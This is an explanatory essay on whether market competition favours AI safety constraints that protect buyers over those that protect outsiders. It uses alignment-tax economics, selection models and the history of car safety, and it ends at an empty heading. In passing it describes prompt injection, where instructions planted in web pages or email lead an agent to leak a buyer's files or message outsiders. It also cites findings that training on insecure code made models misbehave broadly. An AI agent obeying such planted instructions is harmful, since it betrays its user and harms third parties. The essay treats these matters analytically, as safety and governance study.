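# Buyer-protecting and third-party-protecting safety constraints on AI systems

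## Who a safety constraint protects

Companies that sell AI systems limit what those systems will do. A chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a coding assistant asks before it deletes files, and the maker of a customer-service bot trains it not to invent refund policies. These limits are all called safety, but they protect different people. An invented refund policy loses money for the firm that bought the bot, while a nerve agent kills people who did not buy the AI system. A recurring argument in AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should steer the technology, is that competition will lead AI companies to protect buyers and neglect third parties, because only buyers are customers.

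### Buyers, users and outsiders

The buyer of an AI system pays for it, the user operates it, and third parties, or outsiders, are everyone else it affects. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot for herself is both buyer and user, but when a hospital buys a transcription tool for its doctors, the hospital is the buyer and the doctors are the users. Anthropic makes a related distinction in its constitution, the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude's "principals" are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Anthropic's programming interface, and the end users. Someone who merely receives an email that Claude wrote is not a principal.

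A buyer-protecting constraint is a limit on a system's behaviour that mainly benefits whoever pays for or uses the system. Examples include requiring a research assistant to admit when it does not know something, requiring a coding agent to report failed tests, and forbidding an office assistant to send a client's files to an outside server.

A third-party-protecting constraint mainly benefits people who neither buy nor use the AI system. For example, refusing to write a phishing email protects the recipient, refusing to work out a stranger's home address from a photograph protects the stranger, and refusing to lie to a seller while bargaining for a user protects the seller. Anthropic's constitution, as reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), compares Claude, when a user's wishes conflict with other people's interests, to a contractor who builds what clients want "but won't violate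 safety codes that protect others".

Outsiders bear a good deal of the recorded harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that members of the public were harmed in 39% of the cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, and users in 35%, with some incidents counted in both groups. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found that most of 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video harmed someone other than the end user. They cite an earlier count of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, in which the vast majority harmed the user. Part of this difference may be real, since fake videos spread more than bad recommendations do. But all these counts rest on public reports, and they probably understate harm to buyers, because a firm that loses a week to a faulty model has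 little reason to publicize it.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) argues that much of the discussion about AI safety focuses on direct users and viewers and neglects people whose lives a system's decisions affect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a similar complaint more bluntly, stating that "reliability is not safety".

### Externalities, internalities and the alignment tax

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that enable people to make intimate images of someone without her consent. She suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the product's development costs. Refusing to make the image is a positive externality, because it benefits her but she pays nothing for it, so the seller earns nothing from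 her.

An internality is a cost that people impose on their future selves and don't consider when they choose. For example, someone might talk to a flattering chatbot until three in the morning and regret it at work. Internalities can make customers dislike a limit that exists for their own good.

An alignment tax is the extra money or time a safety constraint requires, or the usefulness it takes away, compared with an unconstrained system. The term began in a narrower sense, among people worried about whether advanced AI would be "aligned", meaning that it would do what its makers intend. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The entry doesn't credit anyone with coining the phrase. The earliest source it cites is a 2017 page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, titled "Aligning an AGI adds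 significant development time".

The usual reference is an April 2020 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who separated two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to persuade individual developers to pay it, or help a group of them pay it together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describes the two extremes. Under "No Tax", an aligned system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", an aligned system loses all performance, and alignment is functionally impossible.

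Christiano's distinction between making safety cheaper and paying for it matters here because cheaper methods help whomever the constraint protects, while paying requires someone with a motive to pay. Buyers have that motive when the constraint protects them, but protecting a third party requires a motive other than the buyer's own safety.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into lost performance, development expense, and delay before release. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing power the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to the original GPT-3, even when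 InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Leike added that this comparison left out content restrictions and other safety mitigations, which might have a tax of their own. The result therefore concerns help to the user and gives no reason to expect a negative tax from refusals.

### The argument in five premises

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, set out an early form of the argument. Alignment work makes AI systems more useful and also reduces large-scale risks. Companies already have strong incentives to pursue usefulness, they wrote, and are likely to neglect risk reduction, because of competition, because risk is harder to observe than usefulness, and because much of the damage would fall on others. They were advising governments and foundations on what to fund. Stated for safety constraints in general, the reasoning runs:

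1. Buyers choose among AI products by the value that they themselves receive.
2. Buyers can tell which product gives them that value.
3. Constraints that protect outsiders lower that value or raise the price.
4. Competition moves market share toward products that give buyers more value.
5. Nothing else offsets the loss.

The conclusion is that constraints that protect buyers spread, while systems with constraints that protect outsiders lose market share until sellers weaken or drop those constraints. The claim about outsiders depends on all five premises. The claim about buyers depends only on the first, second and fourth, plus the usually unstated assumption that the protection is worth more to the buyer than it costs.

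The claim that buyers choose based on what they themselves receive would be false if companies regularly paid extra for a model whose only advantage was sparing strangers some harm. Purchase records could show whether they do. A bank that pays extra because it fears a scandal would not refute the claim, because it is still buying something for itself, but its behaviour does count against premise 5.

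Premise 2 would be doubtful if independent auditors tested a dozen assistants for leaks of client data and found no relation between the results and what customers believed about the assistants' security. Data security would then be a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot reliably judge its quality even after using it, and a seller would gain nothing by improving it. This would weaken the optimistic half of the conclusion, since buyers would no longer reward even the constraints that protect them.

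The claim that protecting outsiders burdens the buyer fails where the constraint has no drawbacks for the buyer, and where harm to outsiders also harms the buyer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to model a market of the second kind. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, and each accident, such as a toxic reply or unqualified legal advice, damages the firm's reputation or leads to fines. The firms therefore spend on safety training, generally more than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The provider also gains from safety, because it can charge more for access, but it may invest too little since it captures only part of the benefit. The model covers refusing to assist with misconduct, so buyers might pay to protect others in this way. However, the result depends heavily on two assumptions: that the firm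 bears the losses from accidents, and that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. A refusal that annoys a paying customer to protect a victim who would never have traced the harm to the firm meets neither assumption. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Leike used DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as an example of how safety constraints might affect market share. It launched with safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses, while its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and were more widely adopted. He called this only a correlation, because the products differed in other respects. The evidence is also old and comes from a time when the market was young. He also guessed that a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive for models sold through a programming interface, where customers can switch easily. If a strict seller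 held its share for years against a looser rival of equal quality and price, that would be good evidence that safety constraints don't drive customers away.

Courts, regulators, newspapers and engineers' consciences can make a company bear some of the harm, so the claim that nothing offsets the loss is surely false as an absolute statement. The useful question is how much they make it bear, and for which harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) measures this indirectly. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved, and checked whether each company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or did so in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, which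 include errors, breakdowns and security holes, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power.

That is roughly what the argument predicts, with a large exception. When discrimination or toxic content harmed social groups, filings omitted that type of risk in 85% of incidents before 2024 and in 3% since. Harm to outsiders can evidently become a business risk within a few years. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this happens when someone can make the company pay, such as a person with a discrimination claim, which the public at large mostly cannot do. They observed disclosures rather than costs, so some of the omitted risks may have caused real losses.

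### Constraints that resist sorting

Many constraints protect more than one party. An AI agent that reads web pages or email may encounter instructions that an attacker planted there, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent follows them, the buyer may lose confidential files, and outsiders may receive malicious messages from the buyer's account. Making the agent resist prompt injection therefore protects both. Companies have noticed the risk to themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues report that Meta, in its annual filing of January 2026, warned investors of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Outsiders get this protection without paying for it, but only up to the level that the buyer finds worth paying for.

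People can easily mistake a protection for the customer for a protection for everyone, as copyright shows. Under a copyright indemnity, the seller promises to cover the buyer's costs if a rights-holder sues over something the model produced. This protects the buyer but not the songwriter whose lyrics the model copied, except that the songwriter may face an opponent with more money to pay a claim. A filter that stops the model from reproducing the lyrics would protect them both.

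Refusing to encourage self-harm protects the user, so it is by definition a buyer-protecting constraint, but the user may not want it at that moment and may prefer a product without it. Anthropic's constitution treats consent as one consideration in weighing a possible harm, and gives the example of a user who wants information that could harm only themselves. When the buyer is a parent or a school, they may well prefer a product with the constraint. Limits on flattery also protect users who may not want them, but they can protect other people too. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites findings that flattering systems leave users surer that they were right and less willing to mend a conflict with someone else, such as a spouse or colleague.

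With monitoring software, the buyer and the user can have conflicting interests. An employer might buy an assistant that also logs what employees type into it. A limit on covert logging protects the employee, who uses the product every day but has no say in the purchase. The definition counts her as a user, but in the market she is effectively an outsider, because the employer chooses the product and considers her losses only if it cares about them or fears she will resign.

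Honesty involves two constraints, one against misleading the user and one against misleading third parties. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists negotiating a health insurance plan among the tasks that people may hand to AI agents. Such an agent could report faithfully to its user while misleading the insurer, and the user might welcome this. Anthropic's constitution, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, bases Claude's honesty on the need of people generally, not just customers, to trust what AI systems tell them.

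Some properties that protect buyers also harm third parties. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. If the person a system serves wants to misuse it, the system does more damage when it serves him more faithfully. For example, reliability also makes a system more useful to a fraudster.

The two classes are therefore the ends of a scale, and a constraint's position depends on how its benefit divides between the buyer and outsiders. The copyright indemnity is at the buyer's end, the refusal to locate a stranger is at the other, and resistance to prompt injection is somewhere between them. A constraint's position can also change with the customer. A filter against defamatory text does little for an anonymous troll but a great deal for a newspaper, because the defamed person can sue the newspaper.

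## How competition selects among safeguards

Who would pay for a constraint depends on how its benefit is split between the buyer and outsiders, and this split can be used to forecast market share. Suppose a constraint on an AI product is worth b to the buyer and e to outsiders, and costs c, all in dollars per customer per quarter. The cost includes what the seller spends and adds to the price, and the nuisance of over-refusal, when the product refuses harmless requests. A buyer choosing between two otherwise equal products gains b − c by taking the constrained one. The market therefore favours the constraint if b exceeds c, while society gains if b + e exceeds c.

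Competition spreads a constraint when c is less than b and eliminates it when c is more than b + e, and both outcomes are good for society. A filter that blocks thousands of chemistry students to hinder one poisoner may be one that competition should eliminate. Competition gives the wrong result only when c lies between b and b + e, because it then eliminates a constraint that society should keep. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of product safety. Market forces give companies a reason to make products safe for informed customers, but companies will probably do too little about harm to non-consumers.

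### From value to market share

These inequalities give the direction of change but not its speed. Suppose the constrained product's customer base grows at one steady rate and the unconstrained product's at another. The ratio between the two customer bases, or the odds, then grows at the difference between those rates. This difference is the selection coefficient, s, and after t quarters the odds have multiplied by exp(s·t). *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives the same law for two kinds of trader competing for capital. Written for the share x instead of the odds, it is

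dx/dt = x(1 − x)·s

so the share moves fastest near 50% and slowly once one side has almost everything. Biologists call this the replicator equation. *Evolutionary Model of the Growth and Size of Firms* (2012) arrives at it for competing products whose total sales are constant, but the odds follow the same rule in a growing market.

The simplest way to link value to growth in the model is to set s = (b − c)/price, so an advantage worth 1% of the price makes a product's customer base grow one percentage point faster per quarter. This link is an assumption, and all the dollar figures below are invented.

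In this example, three products each sell for $100 a quarter, and each has one constraint: a guarantee to delete the buyer's data on schedule, a filter that blocks misuse against other people, or resistance to hijacking by planted instructions (prompt injection). Each product starts with half the market and competes for 20 quarters (five years) against an identical product without the constraint. For the data guarantee, s = (6 − 2)/100 = 0.04, so the odds rise from 1 to exp(0.8), or about 2.23, and the constrained product ends with 69% of the market (2.23/3.23).

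| Constraint | b | c | e | s | Share after 20 quarters | Gain to society, b + e − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-retention guarantee | 6 | 2 | 0 | +0.04 | 69% | 4 |
| Resistance to hijacking | 5 | 3 | 4 | +0.02 | 60% | 6 |
| Misuse filter | 0 | 3 | 10 | −0.03 | 35% | 7 |

The filter does the most for society and is the only safeguard to lose share. The exact ranking depends on the chosen figures, but the filter would lose share however much good it did. If e were 10,000 instead of 10, the filter's share after five years would still be 35%, because e is not part of s.

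The filter's odds decline slowly, though, taking about 23 quarters to halve. In those nearly six years an AI company will replace its model many times, and a model worth $4 a quarter more to buyers would outweigh the filter. A strict company can therefore gain customers for years even though its strictness drives some away, so raw market share is poor evidence for or against the argument.

### The break-even share

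Now suppose that something makes the buyer or seller count a fraction f of the benefit to outsiders. This fraction is the internalized share, and the selection coefficient becomes

s = (b + f·e − c)/price

The constraint stops losing ground when s reaches zero, at the break-even share f = (c − b)/e. For the misuse filter, this is (3 − 0)/10, or 30%. If companies count only 10% of the benefit, the product with the filter still falls to 40% of the market in five years. If they count 50%, it rises to 60%. Resistance to hijacking gains ground even when f is zero, because b already exceeds c.

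A regulator could keep the filter in use by making companies bear less than half of the harm. The necessary fraction shrinks as the harm becomes more serious. With e at 100, the filter would break even if companies bore 3% of the harm. Unfortunately, the fraction they actually bear may also be smallest where the total harm is largest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Gradual damage to public debate has all three features.

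This condition closely resembles one in evolutionary theory. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AI systems that compete for resources, some of which people supply. Helping people slows a family's growth. If the help only makes humanity richer, every family benefits, including those that contributed nothing, so the helpful ones fall behind. They can prosper only if people reward them specifically. Lo and Zhao compare their condition for full alignment to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which a behaviour that helps a relative spreads if the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. In their condition, how accurately people target rewards takes the place of relatedness. When b is zero, the break-even condition has the same form, with f·e required to exceed c.

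Lo and Zhao describe a free-rider problem that the simple model omits. Working out which systems deserve a reward takes effort, but everyone benefits from the result, so people are tempted to leave the work to others. The internalized share can therefore shrink over time unless someone keeps paying for the checking.

### Bundles

Customers rarely buy constraints one at a time. A product with all three of the constraints in the table has b = 11, c = 8 and e = 14. Its selection coefficient against a rival with none of them is 0.03, and it reaches 65% of the market in five years. An observer might conclude that all three constraints, including the misuse filter, help the product sell.

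However, a rival that drops only the filter still offers b = 11 and costs 5. Against that rival, the full bundle has a coefficient of −0.03 and falls to 35%, exactly as the filter did alone. If all three products start with a third of the market, then after 20 quarters the one without the filter has 54%, the full bundle 30% and the unprotected product 16%. The full bundle loses share even though it outgrows the unprotected product throughout.

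So bundling preserves the filter only if sellers can't easily remove it from the bundle. A seller can switch off a filter that runs as a separate program, but habits that training has spread through a model may be harder to separate. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, showed how much such ties can matter. They gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When one went bankrupt, an agent with a reworded copy of a profitable competitor's instructions replaced it. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors had no penalty, but every token (a fragment of text) that an agent wrote cost one unit.

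When errors cost money, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the market that charged only for text, it fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that write less also reason less. At the start, an average agent in that market wrote 309 tokens per problem and so lost about 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it within five rounds. The later instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Nobody told the agents the payment rules or how they were performing, so they could not have planned these changes. In a control version, where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

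Accuracy had no price in the token market, but it changed because it was correlated with response length, which did. Similar correlations could strengthen or weaken a third-party-protecting constraint. Pilgrim and colleagues cite earlier research in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave broadly. This suggests that a seller who trains away one constraint might lose others that customers want, which would help third-party-protecting constraints survive when they are bundled with those. But the simulation differs greatly from a real market. It used a single model, its customers paid for wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately chose a link between length and accuracy that was already well known.

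### Slack, conscience and cheaper constraints

One argument, made in early 2023, was that small alignment taxes are intolerable only in a highly efficient market, which the AI market is not. On this view, a few rather conservative technology giants would dominate the market, and their arms race would soon settle into a comfortable oligopoly. Companies were probably already holding back finished models for months, which they could hardly have done under fierce competition. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks was less hopeful, arguing in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that anyone who expects selection to be weak must also expect slow adaptation, few competing agents and little competition.

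In the model, slack is a number that multiplies s. If customers respond a fifth as strongly as assumed above, the filter's share after five years is 47% instead of 35%. If they respond five times as strongly, it is 5%. The direction and the break-even share stay the same in both cases. Slack therefore delays the loss of an unrewarded constraint, perhaps long enough for a law to arrive, but doesn't prevent it. The arms race is also still under way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that people in the industry still object to restraint, arguing that a laboratory which slows its research may lose its lead to a rival.

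Market power also lets a seller accept lower profit. If the filter's $3 is purely a monetary cost, the seller can absorb it without raising the price. If part of the $3 reflects over-refusal, the seller can cut the price to compensate buyers. Either way, s becomes zero. A company that makes $20 of profit on each $100 would give up 15% of its profit indefinitely, which some owners might accept. But AI companies need money to develop their next model, so lower profit today can mean a worse product in two years, and the constrained company then loses share after all.

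Buyers may also care about harm to others. If the average customer would pay $1 a quarter to know that the product won't help harass strangers, b rises to 1 and the break-even share falls from 30% to 20%. The outcome also depends on how that concern is distributed. Suppose that a fifth of buyers value the filter at $6 and the rest at nothing. The filtered product then gains share among the concerned buyers and loses it among the others. Its total share falls to about 41% after five years and eventually approaches 20% instead of zero.

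But that surviving fifth may do outsiders little good. People who care about strangers are unlikely to harass them, and anyone who wants to can use the unfiltered product. The benefit e therefore depends on who still uses the constrained product as well as how many do. The simple model treats e as fixed, so it overstates the benefit of a misuse filter that survives only in a niche. A constraint against accidental harm has less of this problem, since careful people also have accidents.

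The usefulness lost to safety constraints may also shrink. Some constraints take away almost none to begin with, because they forbid things that no customer wants. For example, a shipping company has no more use for an AI system that plans billions of years ahead than for one that plans for the next decade, so limiting how far ahead the system plans loses almost nothing. For constraints that do reduce usefulness, *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a mathematical account of the loss, or "tax". Researchers often treat a model's internal states as points in a space where directions stand for concepts or skills. Young defines the tax rate by how far the direction of greater safety overlaps with the directions that the model's abilities use. If these directions are at right angles to it, there is no tax. Part of the tax arises because a small model has to pack many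 concepts and skills into few dimensions, and this part vanishes as models grow, while the rest depends on the structure of the data and remains.

If the filter's cost halved every year, its product's share would level off at about 46%. If the cost fell toward a floor of $1 instead, the share would be 42% after five years and still falling. Some misuse refusals seem likely to have such a floor, because knowledge of how to make a poison overlaps with ordinary chemistry. However, Young's result rests on simplifying assumptions about how models represent things and isn't a measurement of this case. Cheaper methods help even where they can't reverse the decline, because companies can break even while counting less of the benefit to outsiders. At a cost of $1, they would have to count only 10% of it.

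### Firms that pay for their accidents

Many AI systems reach the public through a chain of companies, and Tsoy (October 2026) models who in the chain invests in safety. In one example, travel agencies run chatbots that might give unqualified legal advice when customers ask about cancelling. The provider of the underlying language model first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency then adds its own safety training, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money and become rarer as safety data accumulates, with diminishing returns.

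Competing firms spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Tsoy's formulas give the size of this effect for five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale of substitutability from 0 to 1), assuming that accident costs above their minimum halve whenever the safety data doubles. The firms train on about 50% more safety data than would maximize their joint profit, but still about 3% less than would be best for firms and customers together, even before counting the direct harm from accidents. Adding more firms doesn't always help, because each one then earns less profit and is less willing to spend on safety.

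The provider has a weaker incentive because access fees return only part of the benefit. Suppose it sells subscriptions and keeps half of what each firm gains from the model, and that quadrupling its safety data only doubles the data's value to the firms. If the firms also add their own training, the provider does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so the final products are equally safe but cost more to make safe. If the firms rely entirely on the provider, its underinvestment makes the products less safe for the public. Tsoy suggests that competition between providers would lower their fees without changing how much they invest, as long as switching is costly for customers.

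In the simpler model, Tsoy's accidents already cost the firm something, so f starts above zero. Competition can then strengthen the incentive, which one would not expect from the five premises, but only for harm that brings the firm fines or bad publicity.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, which Gan models as the outcome of a race. In Gan's model, three laboratories race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, but each laboratory considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds for the group. In the main scenario, they finish in 18 months, whereas they would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

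The uncounted danger explains only part of that haste. The prize for finishing first accounts for 65% of the extra risk when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. These percentages are averages over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. Customers' choices play no part in this race, so a laboratory could feel pressure to hurry even if no buyer cared about its safeguards. The figures are illustrations based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan warns against reading them as estimates. They also leave out losses to everyone except the laboratories, so even the slower pace might be too fast for the rest of humanity.

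In discussing market failures, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a company that postpones a release for more testing risks losing market share to less careful competitors, and that countries may face the same trade-off. It adds that legal liability for AI harms remains unclear. The evidence for such warnings is thinner than their frequency suggests. The 2025 edition acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking and that its concern rested on economic principles and research in other fields. It also said that companies might have stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competitive pressures alone would suggest, because releasing risky models can damage trust and reputation in the long run.

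Companies' voluntary safety frameworks, which are published plans for handling dangerous abilities, fit the model even though they make some provision for people who pay the companies nothing. According to the 2026 edition, the frameworks concentrate on a few kinds of risk. Most cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, whose victims are largely outsiders. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images get less emphasis. The break-even share would predict this pattern if companies counted the same small fraction of every harm, because a small fraction of a mass killing can outweigh the cost of a filter, while the same fraction of one woman's humiliation may not. Fear of regulators could also produce the pattern, and there is little evidence yet on how well the voluntary measures work over time.

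## Car safety for occupants and for pedestrians

Carmakers have sold safety features for about seventy years, far longer than anyone has sold AI systems, so the car market offers a test of whether competition favours buyers over outsiders. Seat belts protect the people in the car, usually the buyer and the buyer's family, while softer hoods protect pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. If competition does favour buyers, seat belts should have spread with little help and softer hoods should have needed a law.

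### Ford's 1956 campaign

In 1949 the carmaker Nash installed seat belts in 40,000 cars. A year later it found that owners had used only 1,000 of them, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation. Many drivers believed that being thrown clear was the best way to survive a crash, or that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. Crash researchers at Cornell University found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, and that only about one injury crash in 200 involved fire or water.

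Ford tried to change customers' minds. Its 1956 models came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly on impact. Buyers could add belts and a padded dashboard for $25, or the padding alone for $16. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it to promote safety. General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, had said it would not offer belts, but was offering them by late autumn 1955. Competition was spreading a protection for buyers, as the argument implies it would.

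Then Chevrolet, GM's main brand, pulled ahead, and by the summer of 1956 Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to the museum note to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

Ronan disputes this. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. The market shrank that year, and Chevrolet had restyled its cars while Ford had barely changed its own. The padding sold to 45% of Ford's buyers, while automatic transmission had sold to only 25% in its first year. Ford said that one buyer in seven ordered belts, though another count puts the figure at 11.2%. Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an enthusiast's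 account, also finds little evidence that the campaign drove customers away.

These figures make it hard to believe that safety repelled buyers, but they don't show that it attracted many. Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after the company had gone back to advertising style and performance. At least six buyers in seven declined seat belts, which were cheap and might save their lives. Across the industry, Ronan estimates, no more than 5 to 7% of buyers of 1956 models bought belts. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) reports that studies by Nash and Ford found customers removing belts in large numbers.

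GM resisted Ford's campaign because its managers feared that talk of crashes would make driving seem less fun and hurt sales for every carmaker. Several critics, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, claimed that GM executives pressed Ford to end the campaign. Ronan relies heavily on these critics here, so the pressure is less certain than the sales figures. But the motive is plausible, and AI companies could share it, since advertising a chatbot as less likely to lie reminds people that chatbots lie.

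Buyers who did want seat belts had trouble choosing good ones. In 1956 the product-testing organisation Consumers Union tested 39 brands, and 26 failed to meet minimum standards. The failures included belts sold as options for Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

### What law and ratings added

In 1965 Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry for neglecting safety. President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. The act let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars and created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Manufacturers soon had to install seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other equipment that most customers had not asked for.

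Even then, most people didn't wear the belts, and in 1981 only about 11% did. States began to make wearing them compulsory in 1984, and by 1997 the figure was 68%. So it was mostly the law that put belts in cars and then got people to wear them. This counts against the optimistic half of the argument, because competition achieved very little even though belts cost little and almost all the benefit went to buyers and their passengers.

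Published crash tests gave buyers influence over car safety again. Customers could compare cars, so manufacturers had a reason to exceed the legal minimum and advertise it. The US government began crashing new cars and publishing the results in the late 1970s, and later turned them into star ratings. Euro NCAP, a European programme that also rates new cars, published its first results in 1997. The Rover 100, a small British car, received one star for protecting adults. Its sales collapsed and Rover stopped making it within a year, although the design dated from 1980 and was due to be retired soon anyway.

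Automatic emergency braking makes a car brake by itself to avoid a collision. A federal rule of May 2024 requires it on new cars from September 2029, yet almost all light vehicles already have it as standard, as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports. The mandate therefore can't explain much of the adoption. Buyer demand wasn't the only cause either, because ratings and pressure from regulators helped. No one has cleanly separated these causes, but the order of events suggests that buyers reward safety once it needs no effort from them and someone else has measured it.

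### Protecting people outside the car

Since the 1970s, engineers have worked on car fronts that injure pedestrians less. Most pedestrians killed by cars die from a blow to the head, often from a hood with a hard engine just beneath it. A gap of about 10 cm between the hood and the engine lets the metal bend and slow the head down. A softer, deeper bumper also reduces knee injuries. Where space was short, some manufacturers added mechanical devices. The Citroën C6 had a hood that popped up by 6.5 cm when sensors in the bumper detected a hit, and Volvo put an airbag under the hood of its V40. Few other manufacturers have adopted pedestrian airbags, even though they work on the same principle as driver airbags.

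Soft fronts spread in Europe mainly after governments required them. Starting in October 2005, a 2003 European Union directive required new types of car to pass tests with artificial heads and legs. The American agency invited comments (NHTSA, 2008) before a United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle rules voted on a worldwide version, Global Technical Regulation No. 9. The forum adopted it in November 2008, and many countries have since written it into their own law.

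Euro NCAP's history is more revealing because its ratings are voluntary. From 1997 it gave pedestrian protection a separate set of stars. Manufacturers competed for occupant stars and often accepted one or two for pedestrians. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined the scores into a single overall rating, so a car with a front that was dangerous to pedestrians could no longer earn five stars. This created the kind of bundle described in the previous section, which sellers could not separate. Buyers who wanted the best rating for their own families now also paid to protect strangers, whether or not they cared about doing so. European law was tightening during the same years, so later improvements can't all be attributed to the new rating.

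The United States moved much later. In a 2021 infrastructure law, Congress told NHTSA to include pedestrians in its ratings. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) adopted most of Euro NCAP's test methods, starting with 2026 models. The agency then postponed the change by a year after a group representing nearly all major carmakers complained that NHTSA had not published the test procedures (Shepardson, 2025).

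NHTSA's first pedestrian safety results appeared on 18 September 2026, almost half a century after the first American ratings for occupants. According to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from ten manufacturers passed. A yellow box on each vehicle's page shows whether it passed, failed, is awaiting a result or was not submitted. This is more like Europe's system before 2009 than its present one. Buyers can ignore the box, and manufacturers can apparently decline to enter a model. The agency's head expects the recognition to encourage better designs, but Europe's experience with separate stars is a reason to doubt that it will.

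In September 2024, 16 years after the vote, NHTSA (2024) proposed a binding standard on pedestrian head protection that would begin to bring the global regulation into American law. As of October 2026, it does not seem to have adopted or withdrawn the standard. FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal rulemaking, lists only the proposal and a further notice from November 2024, and still showed the rule as proposed in February 2026. In its July 2026 agenda, the Department of Transportation gives priority to rules for self-driving cars and leaves most other work "on the back burner", according to *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. If NHTSA adopted the standard now, manufacturers would still have at least two years to comply.

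The agency has also proposed to delay the braking mandate, including its requirement to brake for pedestrians, from 2029 to 2031. It argues that the technology has progressed more slowly than expected. Braking for pedestrians can use much of the equipment that already protects the buyer from hitting other cars, so it should be cheaper to add than a redesigned hood.

Many Americans already drive cars with softer hoods because of foreign law. Insurance Journal (2024) reports NHTSA's finding that most passenger vehicles built on international platforms (basic designs sold in several countries) already include head protection for pedestrians. The proposed rule would mainly affect designs sold only in America, such as pickups. Pickups and large SUVs made up nearly a quarter of American passenger vehicle sales in 2020, according to NHTSA. Strict foreign laws protected American pedestrians when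 manufacturers could sell one design everywhere, but manufacturers had less reason to pay for that protection in vehicles designed only for Americans. This is some of the best evidence for the argument about outsiders, because the same companies behaved differently depending on which laws applied.

### Deaths inside and outside the car

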